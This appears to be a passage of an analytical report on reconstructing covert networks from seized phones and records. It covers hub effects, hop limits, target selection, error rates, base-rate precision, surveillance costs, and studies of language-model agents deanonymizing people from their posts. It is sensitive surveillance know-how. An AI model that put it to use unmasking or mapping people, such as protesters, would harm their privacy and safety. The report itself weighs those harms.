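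The phone network had both hubs and heavy clustering. On average, 16% of the pairs among a customer's contacts were in contact with each other, compared with 0.0004% in a random network of the same size. Radaelli and colleagues found that the phone network's observability fell between that of a hub-heavy model and that of a highly clustered one, and concluded that clustering had offset much of the hubs' effect. Houssiau and colleagues later found its observability comparable to that of the hub-heavy model. Hubs therefore seem to have had a greater effect than clustering, though clustering may still have offset some of it.

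The later version also reports that compromising 0.01% of the customers, or about 140 people, exposed 18.6% of ties at two hops and 86.6% at three. The two-hop figure amounts to more than a million ties, or about 8,000 per compromised phone, while the average customer has fewer than nine. This is possible only if some phone numbers in the data have very many contacts. Two people who have both called such a number may have nothing else in common, so many of the exposed ties would be useless to an investigator looking for a particular group.

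Hubs can also work against the surveiller by making it more likely that a large part of the network stays hidden. Allard, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2013), in *Coexistence of phases and the observability of random graphs*, showed that one large connected piece of a network can be visible while another is entirely hidden. Their results suggest that this can happen in large random networks whenever contacts have more than two further ties on average, which is more likely when there are hubs. They also found that two such pieces could coexist in real email and social networks, though hardly at all in road networks and power grids. The hidden piece breaks up as the surveiller compromises more people. Until then, a map of several hundred connected people may look complete while missing another large connected group.

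Clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know each other, has little influence on whether the visible people form one large connected group. Hasegawa and Iwase (2018), in *Observability transitions in clustered networks*, found that when each compromised person reveals only their direct contacts, clustering slightly lowers the number of compromised people needed for such a group to form, and that this effect almost vanishes unless people have few contacts.

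### Hop limits on phone records

US intelligence agencies could once collect phone records up to three hops from a suspect. The limit fell to two in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA). Stanford News (2016) reported that the change was meant to reduce the number of people whose records were collected in each search. Patrick Mutchler, who had studied the rule at Stanford, said that a shorter time window could reduce the number further.

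A three-hop sweep reaches so many people largely because shared numbers link strangers. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013) gives the example of one Skype user who calls a suspicious number and another who calls FedEx. If Skype calls show up under a shared number, everyone else who has phoned FedEx is three hops from the suspicious number. When the researchers resampled their participants' records, three hops consistently reached most participants. The sample did not represent American phone users in general, and nobody outside the NSA knew what the agency's seed numbers were like.

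*Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) examined phone records that volunteers supplied. Two hops from one number, using 18 months of records, still reach about 25,000 people, according to a summary of the study by Michigan's State Appellate Defender Office.

Official figures are larger. In 2018 the US government obtained 14 court orders for the records of phone numbers it associated with international terrorism. According to the chairman's statement in a report by the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the orders yielded 434 million records, including duplicates, from more than 19 million phone numbers, or about 1.4 million numbers per order. The chairman considered it reasonable to assume that most of these numbers were two hops from the original suspect.

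For reconstruction, the main problem with these numbers is low precision. If all 100 members of a covert group fall within the 25,000, they make up 0.4% of the sweep, and a third hop would only lower that share. A person or program has to separate the 100 from the other 24,900 using information other than hop count.

### Choosing whom to watch

All the percentages for the phone network are for people compromised at random. An investigator with a limited budget will try to choose better targets, and *The Economics of Mass Surveillance and the Questionable Value of Anonymous Communications* (Danezis and Wittneben, 2006) measures how much a good choice helps.

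The study used mailing list archives from a large international political network, with messages from 2003 to early 2006. It counted someone as belonging to a list if they had sent it at least five messages, which also removed most spammers. This left 2,338 people, 373 lists and 3,879 relations, each being one person's membership of one list. The study assumed that watching any member of a list reveals everyone else on it and everything they send there.

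Under this assumption, watching one person from every list, or 373 people (16%), would always reveal the whole network. Danezis and Wittneben repeatedly picked whoever belonged to the most lists not yet under watch, and needed only about 187 people (8%) to reveal the whole network.

But this method requires knowing who belongs to which list, which is what the surveillance is supposed to find out. So they also tried a surveiller who knows only how many messages each person sends. Observers of anonymous communication systems of the time were in roughly this position, since those systems concealed who was writing to whom but not how much anyone wrote. To uncover 80% of the relations, the surveiller with full information had to watch about 3% of the people (70 in this network), while the one with only message counts had to watch about 30% (700).

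The two methods differed little at first. Both uncovered half the relations by watching less than 5% of the people, because the most prolific writers tend to belong to the big lists. After that, choosing whom to watch by volume brought diminishing returns. Small lists of people who wrote little stayed hidden longest, and a few were discovered only when the surveiller was watching nearly everyone.

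A real surveiller starts with little information and learns along the way. Danezis and Wittneben tested two simple rules for choosing the next person under these conditions. One picked the person with the most known memberships. The other also favoured people with unusual positions in the known network, in the hope of reaching new parts of it. Both did worse than counting messages. They do not explain why, but both rules may have kept leading the surveiller back to parts of the network it already knew.

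An AI agent that read captured messages and worked out who belonged to which circle could, in principle, move a surveiller from the 30% figure towards the 3% one. But the two rules failed, which shows that partial knowledge can also make the choice worse, so any such gain has to be demonstrated. More careful search methods, which direct a fixed number of queries to where they are likely to reveal the most, might do better.

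Other studies agree that it matters which accounts are compromised. *Link Privacy in Social Networks* (Korolova, Motwani and colleagues, 2008) considers an attacker who takes over accounts on a social network to map its ties. The number of accounts needed depended on how the attacker chose them and how many hops each account could see. The researchers advised networks to limit that view to one or two hops. In their experiments, starting from the accounts with the most ties worked best, according to *Revisiting Degree Distribution Models for Social Graph Analysis* (2011).

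Knowing the ties helps less when the aim is only to break the network up. Danezis and Wittneben also removed people from their network to see how fast it fell apart. A surveiller who chose people by message volume had to remove about twice as many as one who knew all the memberships. To map 80% of the relations, the first surveiller needed about ten times as many people as the second.

They then applied their results to police surveillance of a demonstration in London, where officers carried a card with the faces of 24 people. In the mailing-list data, watching the best-chosen 1% exposed about half the network, or about 50 people for each person watched. They used that ratio to estimate that police had gathered information on about 1,200 people. The estimate may be plausible, but it assumes that a crowd in London has the same structure as a set of mailing lists, and they concede that nobody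 has shown that other social networks follow the same curve.

### What carries over to covert groups

The one-hop formula transfers best because it doesn't depend on the network's structure, but it does require captures to be random. In the network with ten hubs and 90 ordinary members, a random capture exposes 2% of the ties. If a member's chance of being caught by police is proportional to their number of ties, the first capture exposes 6.5% on average. If the hubs stay out of sight, as a careful group would want, it exposes 1%. A surveiller who doesn't know which case applies could be wrong by a factor of six.

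The formula also leaves out group chats, where one phone shows which people share a chat, as the arrested woman's did in the earlier example. The mailing-list model, in which one member exposes everyone in a shared space, is closer to how group chats work. A group that plans in two or three large chats would be far more visible than the 2% suggests.

The figures for two and three hops are harder to transfer to seized phones. A phone company holds the records of all its customers, so a surveiller with access to them can follow a second hop without capturing anybody else. Police with only a seized phone can see the owner's contacts and shared chats, but they usually need the contacts' phones or accounts to see those people's other ties. For them, the two-hop figures of 32% and 46% describe what they might reach after many more captures.

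Ordinary phone users also have no reason to avoid calling each other, while members of a covert group may avoid the phone network entirely. The PCLOB statement describes a well-documented shift by terrorist groups from telephone calls to newer and more secure channels. Call records could then include all of a member's ordinary contacts, such as a dentist and cousins, but none of the member's accomplices.

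Trained groups may also be built to resist this kind of search. Tsvetovat and Carley, in *Structural Knowledge and Success of Anti-Terrorist Activity*, describe terrorist organisations as dense cells with sparse links between them, often only through the cell leader. Some members also have rarely used "sleeper links" to other cells, such as family ties or friendships from training. In the table above, separate cells limited the visible share to 42%, however many hops the surveiller could follow. Even a few links between cells would raise that figure at three hops, if the records showed them.

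That description rests on public accounts, mostly of Al Qaeda, and other covert groups look quite different. The Hong Kong protesters' chat administrators, who often ran several groups, are more like the well-connected people on the mailing lists than like cell leaders. For a movement like that, the finding that a few well-chosen people expose most of the rest may hold fairly well.

The evidence that small cells stay hidden longest is weaker than it looks. Danezis and Wittneben drew a lesson about terrorist cells from small groups that were just quiet mailing lists nobody was trying to hide. They had no access to the network's private lists, where any secret planning would have taken place, and their data left out everyone who read messages without posting. A real cell might be harder to find than a quiet list, or easier if an informer's tip or a crime led police straight to it, without their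 having to work through a ranking of the most talkative people.

Even a visible tie may not identify anyone. In these models the surveiller knows who is at each end, whereas a captured chat may show only an alias. The pattern of ties can sometimes reveal the name. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* describes a test on the pseudonymized phone records of 43,606 people. Given one later week of a person's interactions and those of their contacts, a model picked the right pseudonym 52.4% of the time. But this reveals a name only if the later records are already tied to a known person, and a surveiller may have no such records for someone who uses a separate phone for secret work.

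Police may see many more members of a network than they can name. Take the 100-person group in which everyone has four ties and police hold ten members' phones. They can see 42 people, of whom ten are known and 32 are leads. If they can match a quarter of the leads to real people, they can name 18 members. An AI agent that matched all 32 would raise that to 42, more than double. Police would still need another phone or some other trace to find any of the remaining 58.

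## How reliable is a network rebuilt from incomplete records?

Even if police could match every lead they saw to a real person, the resulting network would still omit some members and include some wrong ties and some people who have nothing to do with the group. Researchers have mostly studied these errors by taking a network they treat as complete, deliberately introducing them and measuring what changes. The results depend on which errors they introduce and on how the surveiller plans to use the network.

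### Where the errors come from

Whoever rebuilds a network must decide whom to include, and that choice changes its structure. Diviák compares two versions of the 9/11 network. With only the hijackers included, people had 2.84 ties on average, and the two most distant were nine hops apart. Adding their associates raised the average to 4.77 and cut the greatest distance to seven. In the Toronto 18 case, the people charged were mostly from the operational side of a terrorist network. Its ideological side appeared only when researchers added 22 people who had not been charged. Either boundary is defensible, but a surveiller who uses the wider one will list people who may have had no part in any plot.

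The rebuilt network also depends on whom the police watched. Suppose ten people are all in contact with one another, which makes 45 ties, and police tap two of their phones. They will record only the 17 ties that involve at least one of those two. The two watched people will seem to have nine ties each and the other eight only two, so the group will appear to have two leaders even though all ten have the same position. Criminologists call this the spotlight effect. Diviák gives the example of a study of Prohibition-era Chicago in which all the information centered on Al Capone. Diviák also warns that researchers usually have evidence for the ties they record but seldom check that the other pairs had no contact.

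Aliases can lead an investigator to split one person into several, as with Ethel Moorhead's false names, or to merge several people into one. The best measurements of such errors come from databases of scientific papers, which often confuse authors with similar names. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) found that one method of identifying authors by their initials raised network density by 48% on average, because the number of ties changed by only about 1% while the number of apparent people fell sharply. Merging also makes paths look shorter and clustering look weaker, according to *Assessing the level of merging errors for coauthorship data* (2017).

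Such errors could mislead a surveiller about how far a chain of captures would run. *Scale-free collaboration networks* (2018) found that merging makes very well-connected people look more common and splitting makes them look rarer. False hubs raise the estimate of κ, the expected number of further ties per contact, so the network seems closer to its threshold than it is. The false merges in *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011) particularly affected people who seemed to link separate clusters. A courier who appears to connect two cells may therefore be two people with the same name.

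Finally, a member's records include many people who are not members. *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances* (Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2021) describes Project Caviar, an investigation of drug importers in Montreal between 1994 and 1996. The surveillance data contained 318 people, 208 of whom were not implicated in the trafficking. Most of the 208 were names that came up in conversation, and others were relatives or legitimate businesspeople. Treating everyone in the data as a trafficker would have given a precision of 35%.

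### How much can be missing

Kossinets (2006), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, studied a network of 16,726 physicists who had written 22,016 papers, counting two people as tied if they had written a paper together. Kossinets removed authors or papers at random and recorded when the error in each measure of the network exceeded 10%. The error in the average number of ties exceeded 10% once about 10% of the authors or 14% of the papers were missing. The error in the size of the largest connected group did so at about 8% of authors or 15% of papers.

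A missing paper, like a chat that police never discover, removes a whole set of ties from the network at once. In the earlier example, the arrested woman's 26-person chat accounts for 325 ties. If police found only the six-person chat, they would lose 310 of them. If they missed the six-person chat instead, they would lose none, because all six people are also in the larger one. Kossinets calls this overlap "redundancy" and estimates that it was about 38% in the physics data.

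Kossinets also simulated surveys in which some people don't answer but others can still name them. This caused less error, and the average number of ties per person stayed within 10% of the true value until about 30% of people had failed to answer. A locked phone has a similar effect, because its owner still appears on other members' phones. If police held every member's phone but could not open 30% of them, they would lose only the ties between two people with locked phones, about 9% of the total.

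The errors can also bias the same measure in opposite directions. Missing papers made clustering look stronger, while unanswered surveys made it look weaker. Correcting only one of these errors could therefore make a surveiller's estimate worse. Since clustering limits how far captures can spread, the surveiller would also misjudge how much the next arrest would reveal.

Physicists have no reason to hide their co-authors, so Ficara and colleagues ran a similar test on nine criminal networks, including Mafia groups, a Stockholm street gang and kidnappers in the Philippines. They deleted up to 10% of the ties at random, or cut up to 10% of the members, also chosen at random, off from everyone else. They then compared the damaged network with the original using a similarity index, where 1 means identical. Deleting 2% of the ties left the index at 0.8 or higher, but cutting off 2% of the members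 lowered it to about 0.2.

Cutting off 2% of the members removes about 4% of the ties on average, which explains only a small part of the difference. Even with 10% of the ties deleted, the index fell by only about 30%. The index also accounts for indirect connections, so isolating one person changes their relation to everyone they could reach before. The ranking is informative, but an index value of 0.2 doesn't mean 80% of a surveiller's conclusions would be wrong.

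All these experiments use random errors, but real errors depend on how somebody collected the data. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) compared simulated errors with real ones in networks of people and the organisations they belonged to. As errors increased, commonly used simulated errors led to consistent overestimates of density, but real errors did not. Simulated errors also distorted the measures over four times as much as real ones when they added false entries or split one entry into several. Kossinets's limits are therefore rough guides, and a real network could be more or less reliable than they suggest.

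### Who looks important

A surveiller may not need an accurate map of a network to find its most important members. Berlusconi (2012), in *Do all the pieces matter?*, compared three sets of records from Operation Oversize, an Italian investigation of drug traffickers in the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. The wiretap records contained 182 people and 247 ties, the arrest warrant 146 people and 189 ties, and the court's judgment 89 people and roughly 110 ties.

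The people who appeared in the wiretap records but not in the judgment were mostly on the edge of the network. They had 1.1 ties on average in the wiretap records, compared with 4.4 for those who remained in the judgment. The better-connected people may have been more deeply involved in the crimes, but they may also have been the ones whose phones the police had tapped. Absence from the judgment doesn't establish innocence, since many of those left out bought or sold drugs or helped the traffickers.

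Berlusconi then simulated the same kind of loss 1,000 times each in the Oversize network and four others, with well-connected members less likely to disappear. The table shows how often the person who looked most central in the reduced Oversize network was also the most central in the full one. The two measures of centrality are the number of ties and betweenness, which is how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others.

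| Members removed | Top person by ties is correct | Top person by betweenness is correct | Top person by betweenness is in the true top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 28% | 93% |
| 20% | 49% | 22% | 91% |
| 50% | 27% | 5% | 86% |

The person with the most ties in the incomplete record was always among the true top three. In the four networks other than Oversize, that person truly had the most ties at least 73% of the time, even with half the members missing. Oversize may have done worse because two of its members had almost the same number of ties, so losing a little data could swap their ranks. Different records of the same network can therefore show different leaders, but they usually show the same small group of leading members.

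Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Garbage in Garbage out*. They studied a London gang, a New York cocaine ring, an 'Ndrangheta network and the Madrid bombers, each with between 17 and 139 members. They used nine methods, including a machine-learning system trained to break up networks, to decide the order in which police should remove members. They then scored how quickly the largest connected group shrank, with a lower score meaning a faster collapse.

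With complete data, the average score was 0.11 for the cocaine ring and 0.33 for the 'Ndrangheta network. Yeung and colleagues then hid randomly chosen members from the police, running 1,000 simulations for each method and level of missing data. In the 'Ndrangheta network, the score rose by about 0.07 for every tenth of the members hidden. They conclude that missing even 20% of the members can severely weaken the best methods. Wrong ties did much less harm. One wrong tie for each affected person made little difference, and larger errors did not always make the results worse.

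The two studies' results differ partly because Berlusconi tests whether police can still pick out a few leading people, while Yeung and colleagues test whether police can take the whole network apart, which requires a long list of members in the right order. Some of the decline in Yeung and colleagues' results is unavoidable because police can't remove members they don't know about. The simulations also differ in who goes missing. Berlusconi's tends to spare the hubs, but in Yeung and colleagues' simulation a hub is as likely to disappear as anyone else.

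Berlusconi's assumption fits a case that moves from wiretaps to a courtroom, when police already know the main suspects. It fits less well at the start of an investigation, when a careful leader may be missing from the records. Experiments that begin with police data cannot measure this problem, because a leader whom police never noticed is also missing from the original network.

Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025), in *The Game is the Game*, added ties instead of removing them. Their network came from an Italian drug investigation and had 128 people and 280 ties. Police had watched about 65% of the people. The researchers kept every recorded tie and added possible missing ones at random, with separate probabilities for watched and unwatched people. They found that their ranking helped tell central members apart even when data were incomplete. But they added ties only among the 128 known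 people, and the experiments by Ficara, Yeung and their colleagues suggest that unknown members are the bigger problem.

### From a cue to a list of suspects

A surveiller can estimate how likely each person in the records is to be involved, rather than labeling everyone a member or an outsider. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* describes a method that starts with a cue, which is something already known about at least one person, such as their membership in the group. The method then follows the ties between people to estimate each person's probability of involvement, and it names everyone above a chosen threshold.

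In a simplified version that ignores time, each unknown person's score is the average of their contacts' scores. Suppose a seed with a score of 1 is in contact with Ana, Ana with Ben, and Ben with a known outsider, whose score is 0. Ana's score a is then (1 + b)/2 and Ben's score b is (a + 0)/2, so Ana scores 2/3 and Ben scores 1/3. Only Ana is named at a threshold of 0.5, but both are named at 0.3.

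If nobody in this version were known to be an outsider, everyone connected to the seed would end up with a score of 1. The full method avoids this by also taking account of when people were in contact. Suspicion of a person fades with the time t before or after the relevant contact, in proportion to

e^(−λ|t|)

where λ sets how quickly it fades. If λ is 0.1 per day, suspicion falls by half in about a week. Someone who met the seed on the day of an attack therefore gets a higher score than someone who met the seed a month earlier.

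Lowering the threshold finds more members but also flags more outsiders, so it raises both the detection rate (recall) and the false-alarm rate (the share of outsiders flagged). The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, no other method has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. One assumption is that members' contacts are close in time to the cue, so a group that avoids contact around its operations would be harder to find.

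Researchers tested the method on simulated populations that mixed a small covert group with ordinary communities, such as workplaces and congregations. Over 1,000 trials, it worked better when the group's members met at only one or two set times than when they spread their meetings over about 20. A rival method that looked for unusually dense clusters did no better than chance unless the members were more active than usual. This suggests that a surveiller can't rely on network structure alone to identify a covert group, and that a good cue matters a great deal. But the researchers had no real covert network with a full membership list to check the results against.

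### The base-rate problem

A method with a low false-alarm rate can still produce a list of mostly outsiders. Suppose a covert group has 100 members in a population of one million, and a method finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Its list has 90 members and about 1,000 outsiders, so about 8% of the people on it are members.

The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of members among the people searched. If the base rate is π, the detection rate r and the false-alarm rate f, then

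precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With r at 0.9 and f at 0.001, a flag multiplies a person's odds of membership by 900. But those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 11.

Starting from a seed helps because members are more common among a member's contacts than in the general population. Suppose the arrested woman's phone leads to 250 people, including the 25 other members in her chats. Each person's odds of membership start at 1 to 9, and a flag from the same method raises them to 100 to 1. The table compares searches of her contacts, the 25,000 people within two hops of a typical phone number, and the whole population. It assumes that all 100 members are among the 25,000 and that the method finds 90% of the members in each group.

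| People searched | Members among them | Members found | Precision at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 25,000 | 100 | 90 | 78% | 27% | 7% |
| 250 | 25 | 22 or 23 | 99% | 91% | 67% |

The smaller search is far more precise, but it misses at least 75 members. Finding them requires searching further from the seed, where a smaller share of people are members. An AI agent could make this wider search much cheaper, but most of the names it added would be false unless its false-alarm rate was also very low.

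The false-alarm rate is also likely to be higher among a member's contacts than among strangers. A flatmate or cousin may visit the same places as the member, know the same people and share their politics. A method that wrongly flags 0.1% of the general population could wrongly flag 5% of the contacts on the woman's phone. And if the method already treats contact with a seed as evidence, limiting the search to contacts counts that evidence twice, and the real gain is smaller than the table shows.

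Mistakes multiply when police treat the people they have named as new seeds. At a 5% false-alarm rate, searching the 250 contacts yields a list of about 34 people, including 11 outsiders. If each outsider also has 250 contacts, up to 2,750 more people come under suspicion through a link to someone who was never a member. Members may be no more common among those people than in the general population, which would remove the advantage of starting from a seed.

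Independent checks can remove many of the outsiders wrongly included in a network. Suppose police apply a check to the list of 1,090 people that clears 99% of the outsiders but also wrongly clears 10% of the members. That leaves 81 members and about 10 outsiders, so precision rises from 8% to 89%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. But the check must use evidence separate from that used to build the list. If the original error was to match an alias to the wrong person, reading more messages under the same alias will seem to confirm the match.

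### What errors cost the people named

In the search of one million people, police would name about 11 outsiders for every member. The harm to those outsiders depends on how police use the list. If an analyst checks some of their records and rules them out, they lose some privacy and may never know it. If police arrest everyone on the list, about 1,000 people lose their freedom for a time, and police can seize their phones and expose their contacts too.

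A surveiller who took these costs seriously would choose a threshold to match them. Let B be the benefit of correctly naming a member and C the harm of wrongly naming an outsider. Naming someone does more good than harm only if the probability p that they are a member satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

If wrongly naming an outsider is nine times as bad as correctly naming a member is good, naming someone does more good than harm on average only when the probability that they are a member is above 90%. Many names on a list with 67% precision would fall short of that threshold, as would nearly all names on a list with 8% precision. But the surveiller gets the benefit while the outsider suffers the harm, and nothing in the method makes the surveiller give that harm its full weight. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* warns that an inappropriate model may produce an unacceptable number of false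 positives and erode privacy and civil liberties, but its tests do not assign a value to the harm of a false alarm.

Further investigation doesn't always clear an innocent person. Januar and colleagues cite experiments in which police officers assessed a suspect in a fictional case. The officers' first belief about the suspect's guilt predicted how they interpreted ambiguous evidence, and that interpretation predicted their final belief. In another experiment, people remembered and used the presence of fingerprints more readily than their absence. A name on a computer-generated list could have the same effect as a first impression, especially if officers don't know how often the list is wrong.

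Better precision means fewer outsiders are wrongly named, but it doesn't protect the network's members. If they are peaceful protesters under a repressive government, those correctly named may suffer the worst harm.

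## What did each step cost before AI agents, and what does it cost now?

Surveillers don't have enough people or money to read every captured message and check every possible member by hand, so a cheaper method can expose more of a network even if it is no more accurate. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest price for an AI agent, $1 to $4 for each attempt to put a name to an anonymous profile. That price covers only matching leads to people, which is one of the five steps of a reconstruction. Prices for the other steps are harder to find, and so are measurements of how long any of the steps takes a human.

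### The price of following a suspect

Labor costs are best documented for tracking where someone goes. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what US federal agents would spend to follow a suspect by different methods. They calculated an hourly cost of $50 per agent from an FBI agent's pay and benefits, about $131,000 for 2,600 working hours a year. They assumed that covert pursuit takes five agents, because a suspect can easily spot or lose a single one.

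| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The beeper reduced the team from five agents to two, but those two still had to follow the suspect by car day and night. Costs fell sharply only with the GPS device, because nobody had to be on duty while it ran. It required two agents for two hours, to attach it and later remove it, and a monthly fee of $40.

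Bankston and Soltani wrote in response to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed in the case that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police could seldom afford to follow someone for a month, so few people needed a law to prevent it. The legal scholar Harry Surden had argued that such costs work like a right, and that a new technology can remove that protection without any change in the law.

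Bankston and Soltani turned this idea into a rule of thumb for US courts. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the law should replace the lost limit with a new one. The beeper passes this test because following a suspect with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper. The GPS device fails because the beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS. Bankston and Soltani answer the objection that the rule punishes police for being efficient by saying that efficiency is welcome, but a sudden large increase in police power needs new legal limits to prevent abuse. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they apply it only to location tracking.

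These figures exclude the cost of equipment and of reviewing the locations afterwards. They therefore provide no baseline for the analysis that turns a partial capture into a list of names, although $50 an hour is a useful rough price for an investigator's time.

### Gaining access

Tsvetovat and Carley noted that wiretaps are expensive and politically difficult, so agencies try to learn as much as possible from as few wiretaps as possible. When Tsvetovat and Carley simulated a team trying to map a terrorist network, they assumed that its wiretaps would catch only 5% to 25% of the messages, a range they based on information about real wiretaps.

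A single break-in can give investigators access to thousands of people, which reduces the effort per person. Operation Venetic relied on a hack of EncroChat, a company whose encrypted phones were popular with criminals. French investigators copied data from its server in December 2018, won a court's approval for an interception tool in January 2020 and activated it that April, according to Computer Weekly's *How the UK crime agency repurposed Amazon cloud platform to analyse EncroChat*. This took more than 15 months, but they then captured 70 million messages. An estimated 9,000 EncroChat users were in Britain alone.

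AI agents have probably done little to change the cost of seizing a device, which still takes officers and usually some legal authority. They can do part of the work of breaking into a server or an account remotely, so the cost of remote access may well be falling, though it is unknown how much cheaper it has become for someone mapping a covert network.

### Reading what was captured

London's Metropolitan Police could read the EncroChat messages of 1,400 suspects for more than two months. "We could not cope with the amount of data we were getting," the senior investigating officer told the BBC, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside the Met Police’s investigation into EncroChat crime gangs*.

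After police cracked Sky ECC, another encrypted messaging service, a Belgian prosecutor estimated that reading each message and putting it in context would take five to six minutes, which would keep 40 officers busy for 685 years (Lyons, *‘Reading all Sky ECC messages would take us 685 years,’ police say*). At five and a half minutes a message and about 1,670 working hours a year, those 27,400 years of work would cover about 500 million messages. This matches the number police had decrypted by then, almost half of the billion they had intercepted. At $50 an hour, each message would cost between $4 and $5 to read, and all the decrypted messages would cost more than $2 billion.

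The prosecutor's five minutes per message was a rough estimate, and it is a long time for a message that may only confirm a meeting. Police also did not plan to read every message. In Britain, data scientists wrote scripts that searched the EncroChat messages for words connected with murder, kidnapping, firearms and other serious crimes, so that officers could read those first. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) used machine learning to extract text and handwriting from messages and photographs. It bought this software ready-made and had it working within hours, whereas building its own might have taken more than a month. By the time the EncroChat data began to arrive, the Netherlands Forensic Institute had trained a neural network to recognise messages that threatened someone's life.

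An AI agent should therefore be compared with a police force that has good software, at least where the surveiller is a rich state. Such software is expensive to set up. The team behind the NCA's five-year programme for analysing bulk data put its final cost at about £92 million, though the police inspectorate HMICFRS could not confirm the figure because it received contradictory evidence. The programme served many investigations, so only part of that sum belongs to any one of them, but a small police force or a private actor could not have afforded a similar programme.

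Keyword searches miss messages that don't contain the chosen words, whereas a language model can read for meaning. According to Lermen and colleagues' summary, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) was an early demonstration that models could infer a writer's location, occupation, income and other attributes from text with high accuracy. The models used the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, so they mainly changed the cost.

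Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, tested a group of language-model agents on the public social media data of real participants. The agents extracted facts from this material with an F1 score of 97.3%. F1 combines precision and recall as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it is high only if both are high. A system with 99% precision and 50% recall would score just 66%. For attributes that the agents had to infer, accuracy averaged 4.73 out of 5. Both results were far above those of older software that applies fixed rules or picks out names, and Casoria and Romano describe the cost as negligible. They also describe what analysts had to work with before. Existing tools produced false positives, needed frequent repairs as websites changed, and left people to put the fragments together by hand.

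There is direct evidence, then, that reading public posts for clues has become very cheap. It is reasonable to infer the same for seized messages, but the evidence there is not direct. Drug traffickers write in slang and code, and members of a covert group may say much less about themselves than people do on social media. When models have little to read, they guess. Casoria and Romano cite a study by Alizadeh and colleagues in which models with web access inferred the demographics of X (formerly Twitter) users from their usernames. When the models had very little information about a user, they still gave answers, which were systematically biased.

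Investigators who have a profile of each member still need to find the ties between members to map the network. Some of those ties took little work to find before language models. The Metropolitan Police built a diagram of London's criminal groups from phone metadata, which shows which phones contacted each other and doesn't require anyone to read the messages. Language models could add ties that appear only in the text, such as a passing mention of a cousin who stores the goods and never uses the phone. A model's F1 score for facts about individuals is weak evidence of how accurately it would find such ties.

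### Putting names to aliases

EncroChat's users went by handles, and British officers were "working tirelessly" to match these to real people, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police and NCA infiltrate encrypted communication platform*. Some users were easy to identify, including one who sent his full name, date of birth and address. Others could be identified from a combination of small details. A cocaine trafficker boasted about ordering from an expensive restaurant and joining a golf club, and he was the only person on both customer lists.

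Lermen and colleagues automated this way of combining weak clues. Du and colleagues had earlier used language-model agents to extract personal attributes from online accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy, but still searched by hand for the people behind the accounts. Lermen and colleagues used an agent for the search as well.

Their main test used 338 people who posted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed the person's name, usernames, web addresses and other direct identifiers, but left details such as employers, interests and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person from the edited summary, with the option of declining to answer.

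The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly. The table gives this result and those of three smaller tests.

| People tested | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| 36 Reddit users discussing careers | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| 33 scientists interviewed about AI | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

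The published counts for Hacker News add up to 337, one short of the total, but this doesn't affect the percentages. The agent did worst at finding people in the career discussions, probably because many participants wrote about software engineering in general without mentioning employers or projects that would set them apart.

The interviews are the only test with people whose identities the researchers did not already know. Anthropic, an AI company, had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li used agents to identify six scientists from 24 of these transcripts by matching the projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 transcripts of scientists who had talked about past research. They report identifying nine people, 50% more than Li,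 but their success rate was almost the same (27% versus 25%) because they tried more transcripts. They judged the matches by hand because they had no confirmed identities to check against, and they caution that the accuracy of both attempts is uncertain.

Each attempt in the Hacker News test cost $1 to $4, and each correct name cost $1.50 to $6, counting the attempts that failed. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not time anyone doing it, so the saving can only be estimated. An investigator paid $50 an hour would have to spend more than 12 minutes on each person for a $1 attempt to be over ten times cheaper, and more than 48 minutes for a $4 attempt. Most of the 338 people would probably take longer than that, so the saving would probably pass Bankston and Soltani's tenfold mark. If an investigator needed two hours per person, the agent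 would be 25 to 100 times cheaper. But an experienced investigator might also give up quickly on hopeless cases and find some people the agent missed, and only a timed comparison could show how much this matters.

### How much of this is due to the language model?

The agent in the Hacker News test could search the web, so the test can't show how much the model contributed on its own. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system without web search and tested it on matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The system extracts relevant details from each person's text, searches for accounts with similar details, reasons about the most promising candidates, and gives each match a confidence score. It names someone only if the score meets a chosen threshold.

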